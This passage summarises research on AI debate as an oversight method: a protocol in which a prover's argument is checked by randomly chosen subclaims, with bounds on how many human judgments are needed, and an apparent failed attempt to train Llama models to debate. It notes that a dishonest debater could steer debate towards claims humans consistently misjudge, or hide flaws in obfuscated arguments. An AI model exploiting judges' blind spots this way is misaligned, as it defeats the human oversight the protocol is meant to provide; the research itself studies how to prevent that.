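*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with random checks. Alice must say which subclaims are true. Bob first calculates how stable her argument is, and she loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim to check at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, so he doesn't have to know which subclaims are false.

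If Alice is wrong about the main claim, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a subclaim she is also wrong about. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of exposing her, so about 4,700 debates are enough for a 99% chance. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything would require judging 99⁵ claims at the lowest level, or about 9.5 billion.

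This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. Each side also does best by playing honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can need substantially fewer human judgments if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. Fragile arguments therefore still take many human judgments to check, unless a new method can use more than the judge's answers.

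Both protocols also assume the final human judgments are correct. If people consistently misjudge certain claims, Alice can steer the debate towards those claims.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights to debate questions about long passages, with stronger models in place of the human judge. The training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average score was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-weight model, the prover proposes subclaims unrelated to the main claim, and the estimator gives probabilities close to 50% even though it can read the passage.

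Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training, not merely to scale. But their largest model was tiny by 2026 standards and trained for only 120 rounds over four days. They don't think the result refutes the protocol. They also ran no tests with deliberately hidden flaws, so their experiment doesn't show how well the protocol handles obfuscated arguments.
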